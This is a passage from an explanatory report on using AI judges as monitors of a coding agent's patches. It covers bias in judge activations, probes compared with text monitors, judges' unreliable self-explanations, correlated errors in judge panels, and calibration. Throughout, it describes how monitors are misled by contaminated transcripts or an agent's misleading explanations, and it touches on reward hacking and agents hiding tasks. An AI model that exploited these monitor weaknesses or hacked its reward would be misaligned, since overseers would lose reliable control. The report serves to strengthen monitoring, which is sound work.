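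Even small changes to instructions need testing. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports on a benchmark of 15 attacks and 7 defences across 12 models, in which the choice of prompt template alone changed robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

Another approach is to make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model doesn't keep optimising for the same list. It also rescores the model's answers every 20 steps with a stronger judge from a different model family, to check whether the gap between the two judges' scores grows. A constant difference in severity can't widen the gap, so growth suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge.

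If a stronger judge is too expensive, the model's probabilities may show when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. The difference shrank as the model learned to meet the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking around when real improvement stopped, while the judge's scores kept rising.

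Developers can also update the judge as the model changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that repeatedly retraining a reward model on the latest outputs should reduce errors on unfamiliar kinds of answer, but not the steady selection of random error in the derivation above. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that the judge and the model may instead settle on a new, better-disguised form of exploitation. After each update, the company would therefore need people to check some of the agent's latest patches, including those the monitor scored as very safe, because selection concentrates the errors among them.

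## Detecting bias in a judge's activations

The company could decide which verdicts to distrust by reading the monitor's activations as it forms each one. Xu and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how irrelevant cues change judges' scores, looking for a matching change in the judges' activations, and using that change to predict which scores would drop.

### Seven surface cues

The researchers took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and social reasoning, and collected one answer to each from a pool of six models. For each of seven cues, they made a favourable and an unfavourable version of every answer. This gave them 63,000 altered answers with the same facts and logic as the originals. Four cues add only a label or note, one inserts citation markers, and two reword the answer.

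Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10. Their instructions reserved scores of 7 and above for exceptional answers, which left room for scores to rise. The table shows the average changes for Llama-3.1-8B, which gave the unaltered answers an average of 5.84.

| Cue | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other reviewers | Most rated the answer highly | −0.46 | Few rated it highly | −1.56 |
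| Author's identity | Well-regarded group | −0.19 | "Known extremist" | −0.94 |
| Citations | Academic reference added | +0.02 | "Citation needed" markers | −0.79 |
| Length | Slightly wordier | +0.16 | Terser | −0.60 |
| Revision | Carefully revised | +0.77 | Unreviewed AI output | −0.57 |
| Source | GPT-4 | +0.01 | GPT-2 | −0.38 |
| Tone | Scholarly | +0.17 | Gloomy and exasperated | −0.07 |

Unfavourable cues lowered every judge's average score. The drop ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 (d = −0.35) to 0.94 points for Qwen3-14B (d = −0.65). Favourable cues raised the average by at most 0.24 points, even when the two that lowered scores are excluded. Written reasoning didn't reduce the effect of unfavourable cues on GPT-4.1, which under the strict instructions was −0.38 with reasoning and −0.35 without it.

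The gloomy tone had almost no effect. It is the cue most like an emotional context, but the emotion was in the answer itself, so the result doesn't show that a monitor would ignore an angry message from someone else.

A note that most reviewers disliked an answer could be evidence that the answer is bad. To test this, Xu and colleagues asked graduate students to compare plain and altered answers for four of the cues, including this one. The average ratings were within 0.04 points of "equivalent" on a five-point scale. But the students compared the two versions directly and could see that they made the same argument, while the judge scored each version separately. The judge's instructions also listed no criteria, so they didn't rule out using other people's opinions. A fairer comparison would have different people rate each version without seeing the other.

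### Finding the bias direction

Xu and colleagues found that the judge's activation vectors at the final token of the prompt formed a tight cluster for plain answers, and that most vectors for altered answers lay outside it.

To find the direction of this displacement, the researchers kept only the pairs in which the score had moved by at least two points in the expected direction. They then subtracted one vector from the other:

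Δh = h(altered) − h(plain)

Suppose each vector had two numbers instead of 4,096, and three of these differences were (3, 1), (2, 0) and (4, 2). Their average is (3, 1), and dividing it by its length gives the direction v = (0.95, 0.32). The researchers also tried the median and the main axis of variation in place of the average. In a second family of methods, they fitted a boundary between the plain activations and the most displaced ones, then took the direction perpendicular to it.

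Methods from the same family produced nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of at least 0.91. The similarity between the two families was only 0.55 to 0.65, far above the near-zero value expected of unrelated directions but low enough to show that the families don't measure quite the same thing. For any one cue, a single direction captured only 39–47% of the variation in the differences, while five directions together captured about 84–89%.

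The directions also differ between judges. After the researchers aligned the activations of three open models, the directions for the same cue had similarities of 0.47 to 0.62. A company that replaces its monitor would therefore have to find the directions again.

### Steering scores in both directions

The researchers next steered the judge as it scored plain answers by adding a scaled vector to its activations at one layer (h′ = h + αv). They chose the α that shifted the scores most while keeping at least 93% of the outputs valid. The ranking of the answers also had to stay at least as close to the original as it did when they added the cue to the text.

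The size of the shift is the average distance scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction for the hostile majority note shifted scores by 3.43 points, and random directions of the same length shifted them by an average of 0.31.

Random directions are a weak control, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions will almost certainly miss whatever the judge uses to produce its score. The pairs used to find the bias direction also all had large score changes, so the direction might simply represent a low score. To test this, Xu and colleagues swapped in the directions for other unfavourable cues, which shifted scores by an average of 1.38 points. For three other cues, the effect of swapped directions also fell between that of the correct direction and that of random ones. The cues therefore seem to share part of their effect, perhaps a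 general push towards low scores, while another part is specific to each cue.

Subtracting the direction from the activations for altered answers moved the scores back towards their original values. On cases not used to find the direction, this removed 51% of the shift caused by the majority note, 54% for citation markers and 45% for the revision note. Asking a language model to rewrite the answer in neutral terms removed only 9–15%. A company that knows where such notes appear would do better to have its software delete them.

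Steering shows only that the direction is enough to move a score. It also had a larger effect than the majority note, which shifted scores by 1.66 points on the same measure. To learn how the note itself changes scores, researchers would have to trace its influence through the model, for example by patching activations along one route at a time.

### Predicting which scores will drop

A cue can show up in a judge's activations without changing the score, so Xu and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict whether the score would fall by at least one point compared with the plain version. For each layer, the classifier measured how far the activation vector extended along two estimates of the bias direction, then took a weighted sum of these measurements.

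The classifier for Llama-3.1-8B was trained on six of nine benchmarks and tested on the other three, which covered social reasoning, stereotypes and graduate-level science. Its AUROC was 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for GPT-4o-mini, which read the altered answer and predicted whether a judge would mark it down.

The researchers also trained a more complex model based on decision trees. It used about 120 features, including some that describe the answer's content more than the bias. This model scored 0.93 on development data from the familiar benchmarks but only 0.75 on the three new ones. It had probably learned combinations of features that help only with particular subjects, such as a pattern that indicates a lower score on medical questions but not on others. The simpler classifier had fewer ways to learn such patterns. It also did better when the researchers held out five other sets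 of three benchmarks, scoring 0.80–0.83 compared with 0.73–0.76 for the tree-based model.

The company could repeat this mistake by training a detector on patches to its website and then using it on patches to its payment system. To find out whether the detector transfers, the company would have to leave one kind of software out of the training data entirely and test the detector on it.

The test used new subjects but the same seven cues, so it doesn't show whether the classifier would detect a new influence, such as an angry message or a run of earlier verdicts. Xu and colleagues also didn't compare the classifier with the simplest predictor, the judge's score. Scores that have dropped tend to be low, and activations just before the output contain a lot of information about the upcoming score, so some of the classifier's success might come from detecting low scores in general.

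### Why most alarms would be false

An AUROC of 0.82 sounds high, but it doesn't tell the company how often an alarm would be right. That also depends on how many verdicts are contaminated. If p is the contaminated share, h the share of those verdicts that the detector catches, and f the share of clean verdicts that it flags by mistake, then

share of alarms that are right = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

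Suppose 5% of the monitor's verdicts are contaminated. If the detector's readings follow bell curves of equal width for clean and contaminated verdicts, an AUROC of 0.82 means it can catch about 67% of the contaminated ones with a false alarm rate of 20%. Out of 10,000 verdicts, it would flag about 335 of the 500 contaminated ones and 1,900 of the 9,500 clean ones. Only 335 of the 2,235 alarms, or about 15%, would be correct.

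A stricter threshold makes each alarm more reliable but misses more contamination:

| False alarm rate | Contaminated verdicts caught | Clean verdicts flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 335 of 500 | 1,900 | 15% |
| 5% | 182 of 500 | 475 | 28% |
| 1% | 76 of 500 | 95 | 44% |

More frequent contamination would also make alarms more reliable. In Sid-Ali's experiment, 15.3% of verdicts changed after a history of earlier verdicts. If that share of verdicts were contaminated, about 38% of alarms would be correct at the 20% false alarm rate.

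The paper also reports an average precision of 0.98 for the simpler classifier. Average precision summarises how often a detector's selections are correct at different thresholds. The high figure is compatible with the calculation above because Xu and colleagues counted the fairly scored answers as the ones to find, and those were the large majority. Even the weak text-based detector reached 0.94.

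Whether 15% is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. Sending 2,235 patches to engineers to find 335 bad verdicts would be expensive. Automatically judging those patches again would add only about 22% more calls, though the second call would need a cleaned prompt to avoid the same contamination. If the company can clean prompts safely, it may as well clean all of them and skip the detector. An alarm is more useful when the suspicious material, such as an agent's explanation of its patch, might be relevant and the company doesn't want to remove it every time.

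### Probes compared with text monitors

In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) tested probes and text monitors on the same reasoning. A target agent held a secret, such as an access token, and had instructions never to share it. Another agent asked for the secret over up to 20 rounds, and the target often refused several times before giving in. The probes and monitors had to identify the step at which the target would leak the secret, before the leak happened.

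When the target was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that reasons in writing, a probe on its activations during that reasoning had an AUROC of 0.93. Two text monitors were given the same reasoning with the secret hidden. Jev, a commercial model that estimates the probability of "yes" to a question, scored 0.60, and GPT-5-nano scored 0.36, which is worse than guessing. The AUROC compared only steps from the same scenario and round, so a monitor could not raise its score by detecting that the target was under pressure.

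Because these probes read the agent's activations rather than the judge's, the result suggests a way to supplement a text monitor but doesn't show how to detect contamination inside one.

Most of the probes' advantage also came from training on labelled examples, which the text monitors had not seen. Raghav trained a simple classifier that counted words and word pairs in the text given to the agent, and it scored 0.86 for gpt-oss-20b. A comparable probe, which read the agent's activations just before the reasoning began, scored 0.91. On new test episodes with another agent, Qwen3-32B, the classifier scored 0.96 and the probe 0.98, a difference small enough to be chance. Training may also explain the gap between 0.82 and 0.63 in the study of judges, because its text-based detector was untrained too. Training a text classifier on the same judge scores would show how much the activations add.

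False alarms were a problem here too. Only 38 of the 1,825 steps in the Qwen3-32B test were leaks. The probe caught 31 of them, but only 24% of the steps it flagged were leaks. It flagged 5.5% of the steps in episodes where the agent kept the secret, and stopping the agent at every alarm would have interrupted 59% of those episodes.

The probe also failed to distinguish forbidden disclosures from permitted ones. When Raghav replayed the leaks with a rule that allowed sharing, the median change in the probe's reading was zero. The probe mostly detected that a disclosure was about to happen. A probe for anger in the company's monitor might also give the same reading for an irrelevant complaint about an invoice and for a threat by the coding agent, which is evidence.

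### Steering as a correction

If a probe can find a bias, steering might remove it. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried this on self-preference in *Breaking the Mirror*. Llama-3.1-8B compared its own one-sentence summaries of news articles with summaries by GPT-3.5. The researchers then sorted Llama's choices into three groups, using the majority vote of a panel of three other models. Llama's preference for its own summary counted as biased if the panel disagreed and justified if the panel agreed. In the third group, both preferred GPT-3.5's summary.

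The researchers built some steering vectors from the average difference in activations between unbiased and biased choices, and optimised others until they made the model give the desired answer. They tested both kinds with and without labels telling Llama which summary was its own. The table shows how often each method reversed Llama's choice. A perfect correction would reverse every biased choice and none of the others.

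| Method | Biased choices reversed | Justified choices of own summary reversed | Correct choices of other summary reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, labels shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Average difference, labels hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector, labels shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Optimised vector, labels hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning on the panel's preferences | 49% | 11% | 8% |

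The vectors built from average differences reversed nearly all of Llama's choices of its own summary, whether or not those choices were justified. These vectors mostly replaced a preference for Llama's own work with a preference for the other model's. The best optimised vector reversed about half of the correct choices. Fine-tuning fixed fewer biased choices but reversed far fewer correct ones. Warning about self-preference in the prompt fixed none of the biased choices.

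The panel's labels were least reliable for the choices it called biased, which were the ones that mattered most. When people checked 283 of the panel's decisions, they agreed with 84.7% of the "justified" labels but only 43.8% of the "biased" ones. People preferred Llama's own summary in most of the cases labelled biased, so many of the "corrected" choices may have been right to begin with. The main experiment also covered only one small judge and one kind of task.

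Xu and colleagues had an easier problem because they reversed the steering only on answers whose scores they knew had dropped, while the company wouldn't know which of its verdicts had shifted. Suppose contamination lowers risk scores by one point, and the company's software steers the monitor to add a point to every flagged verdict. At the 20% false alarm rate, it would correct 335 verdicts but make 1,900 clean ones a point too high, blocking some safe patches. If an alarm triggers a second judgement instead, the company avoids this problem, because the original score stays the same unless there is another reason to change it.

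### Asking the judge

Judges' explanations of what influenced them often leave out influences that experiments can measure. Still, asking a judge is simpler than examining its activations, and it can be done with commercial models that don't give customers access to their activations.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six judges choose between two answers and give a brief reason. They attached a label to each answer, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points, but none of its reasons mentioned a date. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between pieces of creative writing shifted by 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned a date either. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier, smaller study, also found that judges never mentioned such labels.

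Some judges' reasons did mention the labels, but the labels still affected their choices. On factual questions, the dates appeared in 46% of Gemma-3-27B's reasons and 57% of Qwen3-235B's, yet their choices shifted by 37 and 32 points. On creative writing, the dates appeared in 0% and 5% of their reasons, and their choices shifted by 31 and 29 points.

A judge can leave a label out of its reason without denying that the label influenced its choice. The judges could give only a short reason, and the required format put it after the choice. Marioriyad and colleagues also tested models that are now old, and a newer judge might do better if asked directly whether the date had mattered.

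The answer to a direct question could still be a guess. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets four conditions for a genuine report of an internal state:

- Accuracy: the report correctly describes the state.
- Grounding: the report would change if the state changed.
- Internality: the model doesn't infer the state from its own earlier output.
- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in the state before it puts this into words.

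A monitor that blames an angry message for its score might only have noticed the message in its prompt and assumed that it had an effect. In that case, an engineer couldn't learn from the explanation whether the message changed the score.

Researchers usually test introspection by injecting concepts, as in *Latent Introspection*. According to *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), even Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded only about 20% of the time. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes evidence that models detect an intervention much more reliably than they identify it. It also notes that an injection can make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question, which can be mistaken for detection. This doesn't explain every success, since *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites above-chance detection on a task without yes-or-no answers. That paper also reports that models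 often make up the identity of the injected concept. A monitor might therefore detect that something is wrong but attribute it to the wrong part of its prompt.

Sometimes a model's activations contain information that doesn't reach its answer. In *Latent Introspection*, the model denied an injection in its written answers while its activations contained clear signs that it had detected one. These signs weakened in the final layers. The model reported 39.9% of injections when its prompt included an explanatory document, but only 0.3% without the document.

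If a monitor could report contamination as well as that model reported injections when given the document, it would catch about 200 of the 500 contaminated verdicts in the earlier example. With a false alarm rate of 0.8%, about 72% of its reports would be correct, a much higher share than for the activation-based detector. If it only matched the model's detection rate without the document, it would catch one or two of the 500. Even the better figure may not apply to a monitor, because an angry message may cause a weaker or less distinctive change than an injected concept.

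*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) gives a further reason to doubt models' self-reports. The researchers induced a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and that a probe could still detect at the point where the model formed its answer. Even when they asked about the state while it was present, the model reported it no more often than under matched controls, with one exception in which the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

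Training can improve such reports. The same model learned to name the pain state without error, and *Training Introspective Behavior* trained a 7-billion-parameter model to report injected concepts it had not seen during training. To train its monitor this way, the company would need many verdicts it already knew were contaminated. It could use the same examples to train a probe, which wouldn't require changing the monitor's weights.

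## Panels of judges and why their errors may not cancel

The company could send each patch to several monitors and average their risk scores or take a majority vote. Researchers already use panels of judges. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), three judges from different developers (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) classify each case independently, and GPT-6 Astra decides the cases where they disagree.

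### The premises

The usual argument for a panel comes from the Marquis de Condorcet. In 1785 he showed that a majority vote becomes more accurate as more people vote, if each voter is right more often than not and votes independently. If nine monitors each give the right verdict on 80% of patches and make independent errors, the majority is right on about 98%.

The monitors must be better than chance on the cases that matter, not only on average. If each monitor catches a well-disguised attack 40% of the time, a majority of nine independent monitors catches it only about 27% of the time.

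Monitors are independent if a mistake by one on a patch doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, often by similar methods, so they may overlook the same flaw.

The argument also assumes that nothing shifts all the verdicts together, but panel members usually read the same transcript. If an angry message in it lowers every monitor's score, their errors share a cause even if the models are otherwise unrelated.

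### What averaging removes

Suppose each of k judges makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of their sum contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by k² gives

variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Independent judges would have a variance of σ² divided by their number, so the panel is worth

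effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. With nine judges and r = 0.6, this is 9 / 5.8, or about 1.6. Adding more judges barely helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here. If one monitor's error has a standard deviation of 2 points, averaging nine monitors reduces it to 1.6 points, compared with 0.67 if they were independent.

A bias common to all the judges doesn't shrink at all. Let judge j give the score q + b + eⱼ, where q is the correct score, b is the common bias and eⱼ is that judge's own error. The panel's average is then

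average score = q + b + average of the eⱼ

and b is the same for three judges or three thousand.

A larger panel can make the wrong decision more likely. Suppose a patch deserves a score of 6.8, but an angry message in the transcript lowers every monitor's score by one point. A single monitor with a random error of 2 points would still score the patch above 6 about 46% of the time. The average score from 100 such monitors with independent errors would be above 6 only 16% of the time, because it would stay close to 5.8.

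### How much models' errors overlap

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more than a third of the time. But models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

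*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. Judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after controlling for those models' accuracy. A monitor from another company may therefore still show some favouritism towards the coding agent.

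More recent studies measured panels of judges directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), judges picked the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops.

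| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. A simulation predicted about 94% for a panel of independent judges with the same error rates. Differences in item difficulty, which the simulation allowed for, explained only about 7% of the shortfall. On a second dataset the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%, although a developer would need trusted labels to identify that member.

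A high effective number doesn't make a panel accurate. The three frontier judges had an effective number of only 1.4, but their majority was right on 93% of one set of comparisons. The majority of the ten small judges was right on 60%, counting ties as errors. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five small ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier judges. The mixed panel did best on a second dataset, which was about safety.

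Correlated errors also affect comparisons between systems. If ten judges each compare two coding agents on 100 tasks, they produce 1,000 votes but far fewer than 1,000 independent observations. On one category of questions, Hossain and colleagues found that treating every vote as independent produced a statistically significant difference in 28% of samples where a test that counted each question once did not.

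The average correlation also doesn't determine how often all the judges fail together. Suppose patches come in four equally common kinds, and monitors A, B and C are each wrong on half of all patches. In one case, all three monitors are wrong on the first kind, only A is wrong on the second, only B on the third and only C on the fourth. In another case, no monitor is wrong on the first kind, A and B are wrong on the second, A and C on the third, and B and C on the fourth. Every pair of monitors has a correlation of zero in both cases, but all three fail together on a quarter of patches in the first case and on none in the second.

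Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved this limit of pairwise correlations and measured joint failure among 67 models answering mathematics questions. Every model got the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%) wrong, so no vote among them could have produced the right answers. A statistical model based on their pairwise correlations had predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, and the models were solving problems rather than judging solutions.

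### Juries and reward model ensembles

Panels became popular before researchers had measured most of these correlations. Kohli reports that in 2024 work by Verga and colleagues, panels of small, varied models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. The two results are compatible because Verga and colleagues compared their panels with the average judge, while Kohli compared panels with the best one.

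*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that combining reward models into an ensemble reduced reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in its reward. Ensembles did better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But some forms of reward hacking persisted because every member made similar errors.

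Later work looked for ensembles that need less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes reward models that share most of their weights and methods that average several reward models' weights into one model. Neither approach removes errors that all the members share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), training against a group of evaluators made the reward smoother than training against one, but with long enough training, the group's reward still rose while the model's accuracy on school mathematics fell.

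In the earlier example of picking the best of 100 pieces of work, averaging the scores of nine judges whose biases correlate at 0.6 lowers the winner's expected bias from 0.56 to 0.38. Adding unlimited judges would lower it only to 0.35, because selection can still favor work that the judges' shared bias overrates.

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had reward models pick one of 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. A panel of five overestimated its chosen answers less than single models did and picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often. But it picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had one among the candidates.

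More elaborate ways of combining the scores didn't clearly beat a plain average in that test. One was the method from *CARE* (2026), which tries to estimate hidden influences that several judges share, such as answer length. *CARE* reports better results than plain averaging on other datasets. Kohli tested different methods and found that the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

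### Four kinds of variety

The company can vary its panel in several ways, and each addresses different kinds of contamination.

| What varies | What it can break | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated fresh calls | Random differences between runs | Anything in the prompt or the weights |
| Prompts | Effects of the rubric's wording, the worked examples or the order of answers | Anything in the case itself |
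| Model families | Self-preference and other quirks of one model | Cues that move most models the same way |
| Views of the case | Misleading material that some judges don't see | Misleading material that they all see |

Repeated calls make a score more consistent but not more accurate. A fresh call prevents carry-over from earlier verdicts, but a single fresh call is enough for that.

Changing the prompts generally seems to add little independence. In Hossain and colleagues' main panel, judges' errors were as correlated when their prompt styles differed as when they matched. Kohli's effective number hardly changed with a reworded prompt and fell to 1.9 when the judges reasoned step by step. But Kohli gave all nine judges the same new prompt each time, so these results don't show the effect of mixing prompts. Mixing should still help when a prompt has a known problem, such as worked examples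 that mostly end in acceptance.

The evidence is mixed on how strongly model family affects error correlation. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. In Kohli's panel, the corresponding figures were about 0.44 and 0.39, and the most similar pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different families.

A panel of judges from different model families resists contamination better when a cue moves their scores in different directions. Xu and colleagues' unfavourable cues lowered the average score given by each of the seven judges they tested, so a mixed panel would keep much of that shift. Judges reacted in opposite directions to other agents' opinions, so some of those shifts would cancel out.

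Showing judges different parts of the case can keep the contamination out of some of their prompts. One monitor might read only the agent's actions, another only its reasoning, and another both. This could have helped with Howe and Carroll's small monitor, which approved some violations only when it also read the agent's reasoning. More copies of that monitor, each reading both, would probably have made the same mistake.

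Withholding material from a monitor can make it less effective. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that monitors were much weaker when they saw only actions than when they saw reasoning. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that reasoning helped when an agent revealed a hidden task only in its reasoning. Monitors that see different material can therefore catch cases that others miss. This fits the recommendation in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) to use several layers of monitoring that, ideally, fail in different ways.

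Averaging the monitors' scores can waste this advantage. If the action-only monitor scores a patch 8 and the other two score it 5, the average is 6 and the company's software lets the patch through. The company could instead send a patch to an engineer whenever any monitor scores it above 6. If each monitor wrongly flags 5% of safe patches and these false alarms are independent, engineers would review about 14% of safe patches. They would review fewer if the monitors tend to flag the same safe patches.

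### Disagreement as an alarm

Disagreement between judges helps locate errors. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. On the other 681, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. A person reviewing every disputed item would have seen about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but would have had to review about two-thirds of all items.

The remaining 29 errors are more worrying because nothing in the votes distinguishes them from correct verdicts. Kohli calculates that independent judges would be wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items, whereas the actual rate was 9.1%. An adjudicator who sees only disputed cases, as in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, cannot correct such errors.

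Afrin and Shihab show why scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Suppose every monitor gives a patch a 5. The patch may deserve a 5, or it may deserve an 8 and every monitor may be three points too low. The scores are identical, so no calculation on them can tell the two apart without outside evidence of the patch's real risk. When the judges' errors have equal variance and the judges have no fixed differences in severity, the expected variance of their scores around the panel's average is

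expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − r) × (k − 1) / k

A higher correlation therefore makes the judges agree more while making their average less accurate.

Errors shared by only part of a panel can also make the panel look more independent while its majority verdicts get worse. Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct labels on some comparisons where judges sensitive to the order of the answers already favoured the other answer, so these judges were now wrong together. With 20% of labels reversed, more of the panel's majority verdicts were wrong, yet the correlation between all the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number implied by the votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. The researchers constructed this failure, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

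Disagreement among judges is most useful as a warning when contamination can reach only some of them. If every monitor reads an agent's misleading explanation of its patch, they may all approve the patch, whereas a monitor that reads only the code can alert an engineer by giving it a higher suspicion score.

### Letting judges talk

Judges that discuss a case before voting can correct one another, but they lose some independence because one judge's contaminated verdict becomes part of the next judge's prompt.

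*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a verdict stayed the same after an irrelevant change, such as swapping the order of two answers or adding a note that most people preferred one of them. In the debates, a judge gave a verdict, a critic responded, and the judge could revise its verdict over three rounds. When the order of the answers was swapped, GPT-4o-mini kept 79% of its verdicts without a debate, but only 67% after one round with a copy of itself as the critic. For DeepSeek-V3, the share fell from 82% to 72%. Further rounds didn't reverse these drops.

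Some of this fall may be ordinary noise. A debate adds steps at which the output can vary, and the researchers encouraged the critic to disagree. The measure counts any changed verdict, whether or not it moved in the direction of the bias.

The results also depended on the critic's bias. When Ma and colleagues used a critic modified to ignore the order of the answers, GPT-4o-mini kept 82% of its verdicts after one round and 83% after three, slightly more than without a debate. Discussion can therefore spread resistance to a bias as well as the bias itself, but developers rarely have a judge they know to be free of that bias.

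In another arrangement, several judges gave independent verdicts, and a further model read them before deciding. Its consistency was usually within about two percentage points of a single judge's, so it avoided most of the damage but gave little overall protection. If the company wants its monitors to discuss a patch, its software should record each monitor's score before the discussion starts.

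## Calibrating a judge against human-scored cases

Monitors that share an error will agree with one another, so the company also needs evidence from outside the panel. Its engineers can provide it by scoring some of the patches themselves. Calibration uses such human-scored cases to estimate a judge's errors and correct for them. It works better when the errors are consistent from case to case.

### Separating quality, difficulty and severity

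A low mark can come from weak work, a demanding criterion or a severe rater. Many-facet Rasch measurement, a method from educational testing, estimates the three separately. It models the odds that a rater gives a score of k instead of the next score down:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − α − δ − τₖ

Here θ is the quality of the work, α is the rater's severity, δ is how hard it is to score highly on the criterion, and τₖ is how hard it is to get from a score of k − 1 to k. Suppose an essay's quality is 2, the rater's severity is 0.5, the criterion's difficulty is 0.5, and the difficulty of the step from 5 to 6 is 1. The right-hand side is then zero, so a 6 is as likely as a 5. If the rater's severity is 1.5 instead, the right-hand side is −1, and the chance of a 6 rather than a 5 falls from 50% to 27%.

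The word "severe" can be confusing when applied to monitors. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the model to hate speech, where a severe rater is less likely to call a comment hateful. By the same logic, a severe monitor gives lower risk scores and lets more patches through.

Because the statistical model adds its terms together, replacing one rater with another changes the log-odds by the same amount for every piece of work. This property, called invariance, makes raters comparable, but it also means the model gives a judge the same severity in every context. A researcher who has a judge score the same patches after calm and angry messages can add a term for the message. If nobody records the messages, the estimate of the judge's severity will include their average effect.

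### An audit of twelve essay judges

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used this model to audit 12 AI judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, with the main tests fixed in advance. The judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam marked out of 1,000, and 1,400 English essays that had each been marked by two trained people. Human examiners usually mark only a few of the essays in a study, so researchers need the Rasch model to make their scores comparable. Here each judge scored every ENEM essay at least three times, and simple averages ranked the judges by severity in the same order as the model did.

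On the ENEM essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change it. Llama 4 Maverick and Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of 0.53, although their average scores differed by 149 points. A developer who compared them only by correlation would not see that one was much harsher.

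On the English essays, the two trained human raters' average scores differed by at most about 1% of the scale, while the eleven judges' averages spanned 15–33% of it. Eleven judges will naturally span a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which were 8 to 15 times as large for the judges.

How severely a judge scored depended on the instructions as well as the model. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, the judges' ranking from lenient to severe stayed nearly the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English.

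Repeated calls made scores more consistent but not more accurate. On a dependability scale where 1 means perfectly repeatable scores, nine of the 12 judges reached 0.80 with one call and the other three with two. On the English essays, Sunkavalli compared the best judge's error, averaged over three calls, with the error between two trained people. The judge's error was lower on one set of essays and higher on the other three.

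Severity also changed whenever a developer replaced one version of a model with another:

| Version change | Change in average ENEM score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

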